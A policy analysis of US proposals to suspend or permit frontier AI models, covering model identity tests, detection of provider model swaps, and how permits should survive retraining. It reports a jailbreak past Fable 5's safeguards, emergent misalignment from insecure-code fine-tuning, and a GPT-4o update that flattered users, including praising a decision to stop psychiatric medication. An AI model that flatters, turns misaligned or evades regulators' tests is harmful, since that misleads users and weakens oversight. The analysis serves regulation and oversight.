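| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The homeland security secretary | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI that cost over $100 million in computing power | Introduced July 2026 |
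| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | The federal government | Developers of the most capable models | No published text as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Developers of the most capable models | Circulating in October 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody directly, but release without government evaluation would be illegal | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Introduced September 2025 |

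None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of them. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines by the number of casualties or the cost of damage. A suspension order could cover the developer's internal use and further development of the model as well as its sale. It could also apply only to certain customers or uses, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. For example, the secretary could take Wren 3.1 offline until its developer restored a safety classifier. Orders would lapse unless the secretary renewed them, and would normally extend to modified copies of the model.

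The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte's text seems designed to prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but it might not succeed. The Commerce Department could argue that it was acting against foreign spying, or against a danger too small to count as catastrophic, so the bill's limit didn't apply. An official with weaker evidence of danger could then have more freedom to choose a legal tool. Congress could close this gap by requiring the same procedure whenever an official wants to stop a model for safety reasons.

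Lieu's bill focuses on whether a company can shut its AI down. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order a company to use these means, and a company that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill also directs the secretary to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving an operation that depends on it to an earlier version. If Wren 3.1 failed, a hospital could fall back on Wren 3 instead of losing the service. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

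Under Lieu's bill, the secretary could issue an order only after an incident. The jailbreak reported to officials in June would probably not have qualified, since it caused no known harm and any misuse would have been by a person rather than the model. The revenue threshold would also exempt a new company with a very capable model but few customers, or a developer that published its weights without running a service, unless the secretary changed the definitions.

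The Senate negotiators are considering a power to block the release of models that the government judges unsafe, which developers could challenge in federal court. They also want to require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Officials learned of Fable 5's jailbreak after launch, so neither a power over release alone nor S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would have helped against it. Newsquawk (2026) reports that sources told the news outlet Punchbowl the three senators were close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

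Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that a model posed an imminent catastrophic threat before it could be suspended, and no other agency could suspend one. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) noted that the threshold is high and that the company would itself be subject to the law. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making suspensions harder, but an independent judge would still protect against a weak or political case, provided the court could act within hours.

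### Filings that resemble permits

Some of these bills would require paperwork that can resemble licensing before a company could operate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate one of the most capable models without paying a fee and having a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but would not describe the model, and the bill has no procedure for rejecting it because the model is dangerous. One filing would cover Wren 3, Wren 3.1 and Wren 4. The penalty for operating without a current statement would be $10,000 a day, compared with up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order.

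The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closer to a permit. Developers would have to submit their systems to an evaluation program at the Energy Department and hand over requested information, including model weights. Developers that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But if Wren 4 did badly in the tests and its developer had cooperated fully, the bill would not itself forbid the release.

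The only true license that Obernolte's bill creates is for auditors. The largest developers would have to hire an independent organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety measures. The department would have to revoke the license if, for example, an auditor lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. It would also have to do so if models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the advice. This licensing system is more developed than the one governing the models that auditors would inspect, such as Wren 3.

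The bill would also bar states from requiring developers to obtain approval before releasing a model if the requirement concerned catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, so a license for AI that treats patients, like the one proposed in Iowa, might survive at least in part. But California could not create a version permit to guard against cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the federal government would not have one either.

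## Which model counts as the same one?

No single test settles whether two AI models count as the same one. A regulator could compare their weights, public names, ancestry or behavior, but each comparison gives the wrong answer in some common cases. Regulators of voting machines, slot machines and cars have ways of tying an approval to particular software versions, and a version permit could use similar methods. But a suspension has to cover more than one exact version, or a developer could escape it by changing a few weights.

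### Four tests of identity

The strictest test uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, "hello" produces a hash that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one that begins 185f8db3. The hash has 64 characters however large the file is. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody has found two different files that share a SHA-256 hash. A regulator could write the hash of Wren 3.1's weights into the permit and check a copy against it years later, without storing the weights.

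A hash can show that two files differ, but not whether the difference matters. If Wren's developer changed one weight out of billions, the hash would be completely different even though no user would notice. Saving the same numbers in another file format would change it too. Checking a hash also requires access to the file, and Wren's customers receive only replies. A dishonest company could therefore show an inspector the approved weights and run different ones. To detect this, the inspector would have to examine the servers, or rely on chips that can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded.

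Customers can check a public name more easily, but the company controls it. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger, different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company listed the switch in its public changelog, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). A customer who didn't read the changelog could have kept requesting the old model without knowing they were getting the new one. A company can also sell old weights under a new name, which would be an easy way around an order that suspended a model by name alone.

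A regulator could instead ask whether one model descends from another, meaning that somebody made it by altering the other's weights. Wren 3.1 descends from Wren 3. This test catches renamed copies and light fine-tunes, but it can cover too many models. If Wren's developer had published the weights of Wren 3, other companies might have turned it into a tax adviser and a video-game character with few risks in common. A developer may also have removed the flaw from a descendant by fine-tuning it.

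Measured behavior is closest to what a regulator cares about. Testers send two models the same questions and compare the answers. But unrelated models often give similar answers, and identical weights can give different ones because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on their chips and how many requests they handle at once. Even a tiny rounding difference can change a word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent one model the same input 1,000 times, with the deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers.

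### Voting machines, slot machines and cars

The US Election Assistance Commission certifies exact versions of voting systems. A manufacturer registers with the commission and applies for certification, and an accredited laboratory tests the system against federal guidelines. The laboratory then compiles the final software from reviewed source code under controlled conditions and records a hash of each file. Election officials can later calculate the hashes on their own machines and compare them with the recorded ones. The federal program is voluntary, but many states require certification.

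A manufacturer that changes a certified voting system normally has to get the modified version certified, though the laboratory can concentrate on what changed. If a change is too small to affect how the system works or how reliable it is, the laboratory reviews it and the commission approves it without a full round of testing. In 2020, weeks before the November election, a laboratory recommended this process for a fix to Georgia's touchscreens, which had sometimes failed to display every candidate in a crowded Senate race.

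The commission can also decertify a system that no longer meets the standards or that someone has altered without approval. It first investigates, notifies the manufacturer of the problem, and gives the manufacturer a chance to respond and fix it. The manufacturer can appeal the decision. This process would be too slow for a dangerous AI model, but it suits voting machines, which counties use only a few times a year and can't replace quickly.

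Nevada approves slot machine software in a similar way. The manufacturer submits a game for laboratory testing, which covers the random number generator and the share of bets the machine pays back. Regulators can require a trial on a casino floor before final approval. Inspectors then check the software in casinos against a recorded signature, usually a hash. A changed version needs new approval, and regulators can revoke a version's approval and have casinos remove it. These checks depend on honest inspectors. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gaming regulator, secretly rigged slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence.

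UN Regulation 156, which the European Union and Japan apply to new vehicles, allows more change. The approval authority first examines how a carmaker manages software updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The carmaker gives the software behind a regulated function, such as steering, an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. It also records which software versions the number covers. Before each update, the carmaker assesses whether the change could affect anything the vehicle's approval depends on. If so, it must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, and then change the number. Otherwise, it can install the update and keep the number.

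Under this system, a carmaker can update the music player without asking anyone, but the carmaker decides which updates matter. That works reasonably well when engineers can trace which functions a change affects, but the effects of fine-tuning are much harder to trace. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. Their test could often detect the difference after one training pass through the code. Wren's developer might therefore sincerely but wrongly report that a fine-tune affected only tax advice.

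A regulator could still apply the car rules to Wren's frequently changing filters and tools, and the stricter voting-machine rules to its weights. Voting officials can check the machine in front of them, an advantage an AI regulator would lack.

### Unannounced changes

In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. The general name "GPT-4" covered both versions, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI openly labeled them as different. The study nevertheless became well known as evidence that a chatbot can change while people are using it.

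Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, almost all involving models with published weights, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish new weights from new chips or software. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply.

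The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues detected model changes using only the text of the replies. It used prompts for which a model's top two choices of first word are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model alters which one is more likely. Over 23 days, 8 of the 53 endpoints changed and did not change back, including Together AI's redirected Mistral model.

A deployed model's behavior can change while its weights stay the same, and a regulator who checks only the hash of the weights would miss such changes. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered standing instructions on three occasions, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. The same year, bugs in the software that runs Anthropic's models degraded responses to up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues report that the bugs put Thai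 or Chinese characters in some replies to English prompts.

### Can a tester tell which model is answering?

Researchers developed most of these tests to catch providers that cheat customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might advertise Llama 3.1 405B but answer with the much smaller 70B model to save money. A regulator would worry about a related trick, in which Wren's developer keeps running the suspended Wren 3.1 under the name Wren 3.

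Gao and colleagues compared answers from a provider with answers from a trusted copy of the model. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, their test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4 percent of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints as different from the weights Meta had released. Some differed from Meta's version more than an entirely different model would have. The test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family.

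A provider that switches models for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a test for this. The tester runs each answer through a trusted copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely that model would be to produce those words. Honest providers choose different settings, which can make all their answers more or less unlikely, so the tester adjusts for this. The tester then flags the provider if too many answers are still very unlikely.

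| Test | What the tester needs | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | About 250 answers | Caught a median of 77% of compressed or watermarked models, with 5% false alarms |
| *API-TAIL* | The weights | 200 answers | Caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 setups where another model wrote 10% of answers, with at most 6.9% false alarms |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The weights and the provider's random seed | 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) | Separated heavily compressed models from honest ones almost perfectly |

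The random seed is the starting number that determines a model's random choices. When the provider and the tester use the same seed and weights, more than 98 percent of their tokens match, so mismatches are easy to notice. A regulator could require providers to share their seeds, but a private customer usually can't.

The test in *API-TAIL* missed an older release from the same family, Qwen3.6-27B, when the developer's own platform supplied a tenth of the answers under ordinary user settings. Doubling the sample to 400 answers did not help. When a different provider ran the same release, the test detected it 69 percent of the time with 200 answers. Wren 3 and Wren 3.1 would also be closely related, so a suspended version could be hard to spot behind a permitted one.

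A provider could recognize a regulator's test questions and send them to the permitted model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Honest providers could also fail. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a regulator that tested 1,000 honest services would wrongly flag about 50 of them. A failed test is therefore a good reason to inspect a provider's servers, but not enough to suspend a permit.

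### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two Claude models that the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026, share one underlying model but have different safeguards, so whether they count as the same model depends on the test. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch to the older Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Testers would therefore find almost no difference on everyday questions but a large one on requests for help with hacking.

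The name "Fable 5" also covers more than one set of weights, because Opus 4.8 answers some requests and the classifiers have their own weights. Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. That would make three deployed systems built on one set of weights, so a permit for each system would mean three permits. A permit that named only the weights would have let Anthropic sell Mythos 5 to the public.

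Anthropic's safety testing suggests that evidence about a model's weights carries over to other systems that use the same weights, but evidence about safeguards usually doesn't. The company ran its automated test for misbehavior, such as deceiving users, on Mythos 5 and expected similar results for Fable 5 because the underlying model was the same. It tested Fable 5's classifiers separately.

The same reasoning applies to suspensions. If the weights had a hidden tendency to sabotage software, a regulator would have good reason to stop all three systems. The jailbreak Amazon reported bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, so it was a much weaker reason to take Mythos 5 away from the vetted organizations that had it because it had fewer safeguards.

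When Fable 5 returned behind its new classifier, Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* reported that the underlying model "hasn't fundamentally changed". That is probably right, but an outsider can't confirm it. If the government had recorded a hash of the model in June, its inspectors could have checked this in minutes.

### The FRONTIER Act's rule on related models

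The FRONTIER Act, a bill Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is meant to stop a developer from escaping an emergency order by altering the model. Section 8(d)(3) treats modified and derived models differently.

An order would cover any model made by modifying the suspended model's weights. The bill's examples include fine-tuning, quantization (storing each weight less precisely to save memory), pruning (removing some of the weights) and merging with another model. The bill sets no minimum amount of modification, so one step of fine-tuning would be enough. It also sets no date, so an order would cover copies that already existed.

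An order would also cover a derived model if its developer trained it "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer). This applies only to models developed after the developer receives the order, so a model that the company had finished training on Wren 3.1's answers the day before would not be covered. The bill leaves unclear whether a model halfway through training when the order arrives would be covered.

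Both rules apply unless the order provides otherwise, and the commerce secretary can always name more models. The secretary would often need to, because the rules cover a model's descendants but not its ancestors. An order against Wren 3.1 would automatically cover Wren 3.2, which was fine-tuned from it. The order would not automatically cover Wren 3, even though Wren 3.1 may have inherited the flaw from that model. A repaired copy of Wren 3.1 would stay suspended until the secretary lifted the order for it, even if the repair worked.

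An emergency order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It probably would not bind a rival that had secretly copied Wren by collecting its answers, or a stranger who had downloaded published weights, because neither would be acting together with Wren's developer. The secretary would need a separate order against the rival, and could issue one only if the rival's model was itself large enough to fall under the bill and posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

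### Proving "in substantial part"

The bill does not define "in substantial part". Suppose another company trains a model called Heron on 10 trillion words, of which 50 billion, or 0.5 percent, are Wren 3.1's answers. If those answers are worked solutions to hacking problems, they could account for most of Heron's skill at hacking. A court would call the share insubstantial if it counted words, but might call it substantial if it considered where the dangerous ability came from.

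The best evidence would be Heron's training records, which its developer keeps. Wren's logs could show that someone bought billions of words of answers, but not what the buyer did with them. Logs also get deleted; Anthropic, for example, keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help detect misuse, then deletes it in almost all cases. This is good for privacy but leaves little to examine months later.

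Investigators could also look for traces in Heron itself. If Wren's developer had watermarked Wren's text by slightly favoring certain words, a model trained on that text might favor the same words. Without a watermark, similar writing is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of chatbot text and Heron could have learned Wren's style from it without Heron's developer intending that. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family resemble each other more than models of the same size do, and suggest that training data is part of the reason. Resemblance can show that two models learned from similar material, but not that one learned from the other.

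A better rule could require large developers to keep a list of every AI model whose outputs they used to write, select or grade training data, instead of requiring the regulator to measure a share. If Wren 3.1 appeared on Heron's list, the regulator could test Heron for the flaw. If the developer had kept no list, the regulator could presume that Heron was a derived model until the developer showed otherwise. This rule would still miss a developer that lied, but it is easier to prove that a record is false than to prove a "substantial part".

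### One suspended model and five successors

Suppose the commerce secretary suspends Wren 3.1 under the FRONTIER Act because it helps people break into hospital networks. The table shows whether each of five possible successors would count as Wren 3.1 under each test and under the bill.

| Successor | Same hash? | Same name? | Descended from Wren 3.1? | Same behavior? | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
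| Wren 3.1 behind a new classifier | Yes | Yes, unless the company renames it | Same weights | Mostly, except where the classifier blocks requests | Yes, unless the order allows it with that safeguard |
| Wren 3.1 with compressed weights | No | Usually | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| Wren 3.2, a light fine-tune | No | No | Yes | Mostly, and the flaw may remain | Yes |
| Heron, made by Wren's developer and trained on Wren 3.1's answers | No | No | Not through its weights | Similar in what it learned from Wren | Only if developed after the order and trained "in substantial part" on those answers |
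| Wren 4, a fresh training run | No | No | No | Unknown until tested | No, unless the secretary names it |

The hash test matches only the version with a new classifier, which might be the safest of the five. It misses the compressed copy, which is probably the most dangerous because it has almost the same abilities and runs on cheaper computers. The name test makes a similar mistake with Wren 3.2. The descent test works well for the compressed copy and the fine-tune, but it can't show whether either still has the flaw.

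Wren 4 could count as a derived model, even though its weights started out random, if Wren 3.1 wrote or graded many of its training examples after the order arrived. Developers often use an existing model this way to train the next one. Wren 4 could also have the same flaw without being derived from Wren 3.1 at all, if both learned from the same hacking manuals, and then only a test for the flaw itself would find it.

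### What the permit and the suspension should cover

A permit should name both the weights and the system around them. For the weights, it should list hashes, including one for each compressed copy the developer wants to run. Compression can change behavior, so each copy should pass at least a short round of tests. For the rest of the system, the permit should list the safeguards that must stay in place and how well they must perform. The developer could then improve a classifier without asking, but would need approval to remove one. Similarly, a carmaker can install an update that doesn't affect the car's approval.

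To compare a new classifier with the old one, the regulator would need a fixed set of tests that every new classifier had to pass, and would have to keep some questions secret so developers couldn't train for them. Blocking one reported jailbreak, as Anthropic's new classifier did, would not be enough, because a new classifier could do that and still be worse than the old one at stopping something else.

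A suspension should cover more models than the permit did, at least at first. The permit covers exact weights, so any altered copy would need its own, and the developer couldn't legally release Wren 3.2 just to get around a suspension of Wren 3.1. But some descendants of the suspended model may already have permits. If the fault is in the weights, the order should cover all descendants until someone tests them, because they probably share the fault and the developer can alter a model faster than a regulator can investigate. If the fault is only in a safeguard, the order should cover only the systems that rely on that safeguard.

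This would sometimes stop models that have caused no harm. For example, a hospital might have fine-tuned Wren 3.1 to summarize X-ray reports and removed its ability to write computer code. The regulator should publish what it is testing for, without giving attackers instructions, and allow any descendant that passes back into use. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, since the secretary can exempt models in the order or lift it in part, but the bill doesn't require a test for each descendant.

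The regulator should be more cautious about suspending ancestors and derived models. It should test Wren 3 immediately, since customers are likely to move back to it, but suspend it only if it has the flaw. Heron should also be tested and suspended only if it has the flaw. An automatic ban on every model that learned from Wren 3.1 would be nearly impossible to enforce against companies that hide their training data, so it would mainly affect those that keep honest records.

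## Does a permit survive retraining?

A permit should survive retraining only if the new version passes the same safety tests as the old one, however small the change to its weights. Most existing rules for medical devices, nuclear plants and AI instead depend on the size of the change, what the regulator agreed to beforehand, or the permit holder's own judgment.

If a permit lists the exact weights it covers, a retrained model falls outside the permit until somebody adds the new version. Suppose Wren's developer fine-tunes Wren 3.1 and calls the result Wren 3.2. A regulator could choose among four rules for adding Wren 3.2 to the permit.

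| Rule | What happens to Wren 3.2 | Closest working example |
|---|---|---|
| Every change voids the permit | The developer applies again | US certification of voting machines |
| Only large changes void it | The permit covers Wren 3.2 unless the retraining passed a set size | EU guidelines on general-purpose models |
| Changes inside an agreed plan keep it | The permit covers Wren 3.2 if the plan allowed that kind of change and the new version passes the planned tests | US rules for medical AI |
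| The holder judges | The developer answers a fixed list of questions, records its reasons, and applies only if an answer requires it | US rules for nuclear plants |

### Medical AI and pre-approved change plans

A US manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. That rule suits a hip implant better than software its maker wants to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers include a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, in the original application. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without seeking separate authorization for each one, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

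The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer first describes the changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will develop, test and release them, including the data it will use and the score a new version must reach. Finally, it assesses how the changes could help or harm patients.

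In February 2020 the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. Its maker had included a plan for changes in future versions. In one study supporting the authorization, eight nurses who were not ultrasound experts used the software, and five cardiologists judged the pictures. A retrained version could be tested the same way, because a cardiologist can judge whether a picture is good enough.

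*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that a change outside the plan can still require a new application. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of an alarm for intensive-care patients. If the plan covered reducing false alarms, the maker could retrain the software to do that. But if the maker also wanted to claim that the new version could predict a crisis 15 minutes ahead, it would have to go back to the FDA.

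Wren's developer could write a plan for routine work, such as training the model to refuse more kinds of hacking requests. The plan could name the tests and the passing scores. It would give weaker protection than the plan for Caption Guidance, though, because the developer would also need to show that Wren had not become worse at anything else, and nobody has a complete list of what Wren does.

A new version can also pass all its own tests and still cause problems in other systems that use it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system scores surgical patients' risk and another uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker retrains it under an agreed plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm may perform worse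 even though nobody has changed it. A developer whose model is built into thousands of other products can't test them all.

### Nuclear plants and the eight criteria

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves more decisions to the license holder. Every reactor has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and what would happen in various accidents. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the license holder can change the plant without the NRC's approval unless the change requires new technical specifications in the license or meets any of eight criteria. The full text is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

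Under four of the criteria, the owner must get a license amendment before making a change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of accidents or equipment failures the report already covers. Two others apply if the change could cause a new type of accident or make equipment fail with a different result. The last two cover the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and a switch to a different method of analysis.

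An owner that wants to install a newer model of cooling pump can go ahead if its engineers conclude that the new pump is no more likely to fail than the old one and can't fail in a new way. The owner must write down its reasons, keep them until the license ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. On that schedule, a developer that released four versions of Wren a year could release eight before its regulator heard about the first.

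"Minimal" is also hard to define. In 1999 the NRC's staff proposed to treat an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used no more than 10 percent of the gap between the plant's current figure and the regulatory guideline. Advisers objected that the choice of 10 percent was not sufficiently justified, in comments the NRC published. Small changes can also add up. If an owner made ten changes that each used 10 percent of the remaining gap, only about 35 percent of the original gap (0.9^10) would be left.

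The owner's judgment can be wrong, too. When Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant, it relied on this rule to conclude that the new design did not need the NRC's prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear on many other tubes, and neither reactor ran again. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed opportunities to find weaknesses in the company's evaluation.

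An AI developer would have even more trouble answering such questions. The nuclear criteria compare each change with an analysis of particular accidents. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the NRC has warned that the criteria may not readily apply to plants whose licenses rely more heavily on probability estimates. For a chatbot, the hardest question would be whether a fine-tune could create a new kind of failure, and experiments on fine-tuning suggest that developers often can't tell by looking at the training data.

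### The EU's two tests for a changed AI

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A modification is substantial if the company did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the act or changes the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the company specified in advance don't count. A company can therefore avoid some reassessments by planning changes ahead of time, much as it can under the FDA's rules.

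Schnurr uses the example of a retailer's software for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses the software to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Whether retraining on the last twelve months of applications also counts is less clear, because it might change how accurate the software is for different demographic groups. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

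Under EU guidance on product rules, companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect. This makes sense for a machine with a new motor, but it is hard to name any part of a language model's behavior that fine-tuning is certain to leave unaffected.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take another approach. Under them, a model's life begins with its large initial training run, called pretraining, and includes any later training by the same developer, before or after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that this includes fine-tuning. Wren 3, 3.1 and 3.2 would therefore be one model, and Wren 4, which came from a new pretraining run, would be another.

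The developer still has duties after an update. If its model is among the most capable, it must keep assessing serious risks throughout the model's life, including before key decisions. But no amount of fine-tuning by the developer would restart the process.

Another company that modifies Wren takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission's marker for a significant change is that the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission calls this a high threshold and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it.

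The same update can have different consequences under the two sets of rules. If Wren's developer replaced Wren 3 with Wren 3.1, the Commission would treat them as one continuing model. But a company whose tool for ranking job applicants was built on Wren might need a new assessment if the update changed the tool's accuracy and the company had not planned for that change.

The Commission wrote the one-third marker to decide who must keep documents and assess risks, not to test whether a model is still safe to run. But it justifies the marker partly on the grounds that it expects a modification that large to change a model's risks significantly. Someone drafting a permit law might borrow the marker because it is a simple number, so the harm a smaller change can do is worth checking.

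### How little retraining can change a model's behavior

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a small fine-tune on one subject could make a model behave badly on many others. They took 6,000 ordinary coding requests, paired each with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it, and fine-tuned several models on the pairs. The models then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it.

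*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the rates of bad answers as roughly 20 percent for GPT-4o, about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, and 4.7 percent for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that Betley's group picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that GPT-4o's rate was 6 percent on 48 questions the group had chosen in advance.

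This training takes very little compute. The Commission's guidelines estimate the operations needed to train a large language model as 6 × parameters (the model's weights) × training tokens. Alibaba trained the general version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32.5 billion parameters, on about 18 trillion tokens. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes training on the same insecure code with a limit of 1,024 tokens per example. With that limit, one pass through 6,000 examples uses at most about 6.1 million tokens.

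| | Training tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 100% |
| One-third marker | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Insecure-code fine-tune | At most 6.1 million | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.00003% |

The fine-tune is about a million times too small to reach the marker. Lowering the marker to a thousandth of the original compute would still leave the fine-tune almost 3,000 times too small. A marker low enough to catch it would catch nearly all other fine-tunes, so the regulator would be back to reviewing nearly every change.

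The amount of change in the weights is no better a guide. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code by adjusting every weight, 0.3 percent of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 3.4 percent when they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

Researchers at OpenAI have a plausible explanation for why so little training is enough. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is strongest when the model processes the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the normal model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The model had apparently learned to imitate such characters during pretraining, and the insecure code made it do so more often.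 In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) linked similar patterns in four other models to web pages about villains and domination.

Most fine-tunes won't do this. Betley's group used deliberately bad data, and Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only two of 12 models with public weights. In five of the seven training runs where the effect appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill being taught. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. But both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports worse behavior after insecure-code training in all four large models it covers. A permit system would probably apply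 to models of about that size or larger.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

An ordinary update can make a model behave worse even when nobody has deliberately added bad data. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples, including one in which the model praised a decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

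OpenAI said it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. People often like agreement, and the company thought the new signal had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and released the update anyway.

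The Commission's guidelines count GPT-4o as the same model before and after the update. OpenAI also kept the name, as it had through earlier updates to the model's personality. A retesting rule would have stopped the release only if the tests had checked for flattery, or if someone had given more weight to the expert testers' doubts. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it still had the previous version ready to run, so a permit should require developers to keep the previous version ready.

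### When a strict rule delays a fix

If every change voided the permit, OpenAI would have needed approval for the flattering version, but the same rule would also delay repairs. Even a mistaken belief in such a rule can do harm. Some medical device manufacturers and hospitals thought the FDA had to review every security patch, so the agency has had to explain publicly that it usually doesn't need to.

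Suppose that on March 1 researchers discover a jailbreak that gets Wren 3.1 to write working attacks on hospital networks. The developer needs two days to fine-tune the model to refuse and one more day to test the new version, Wren 3.2. If Wren 3.2 needs a new permit, the review takes 90 days, the period set in the 2024 Senate bill.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Wren 3.2 goes live | Main danger |
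|---|---|---|---|
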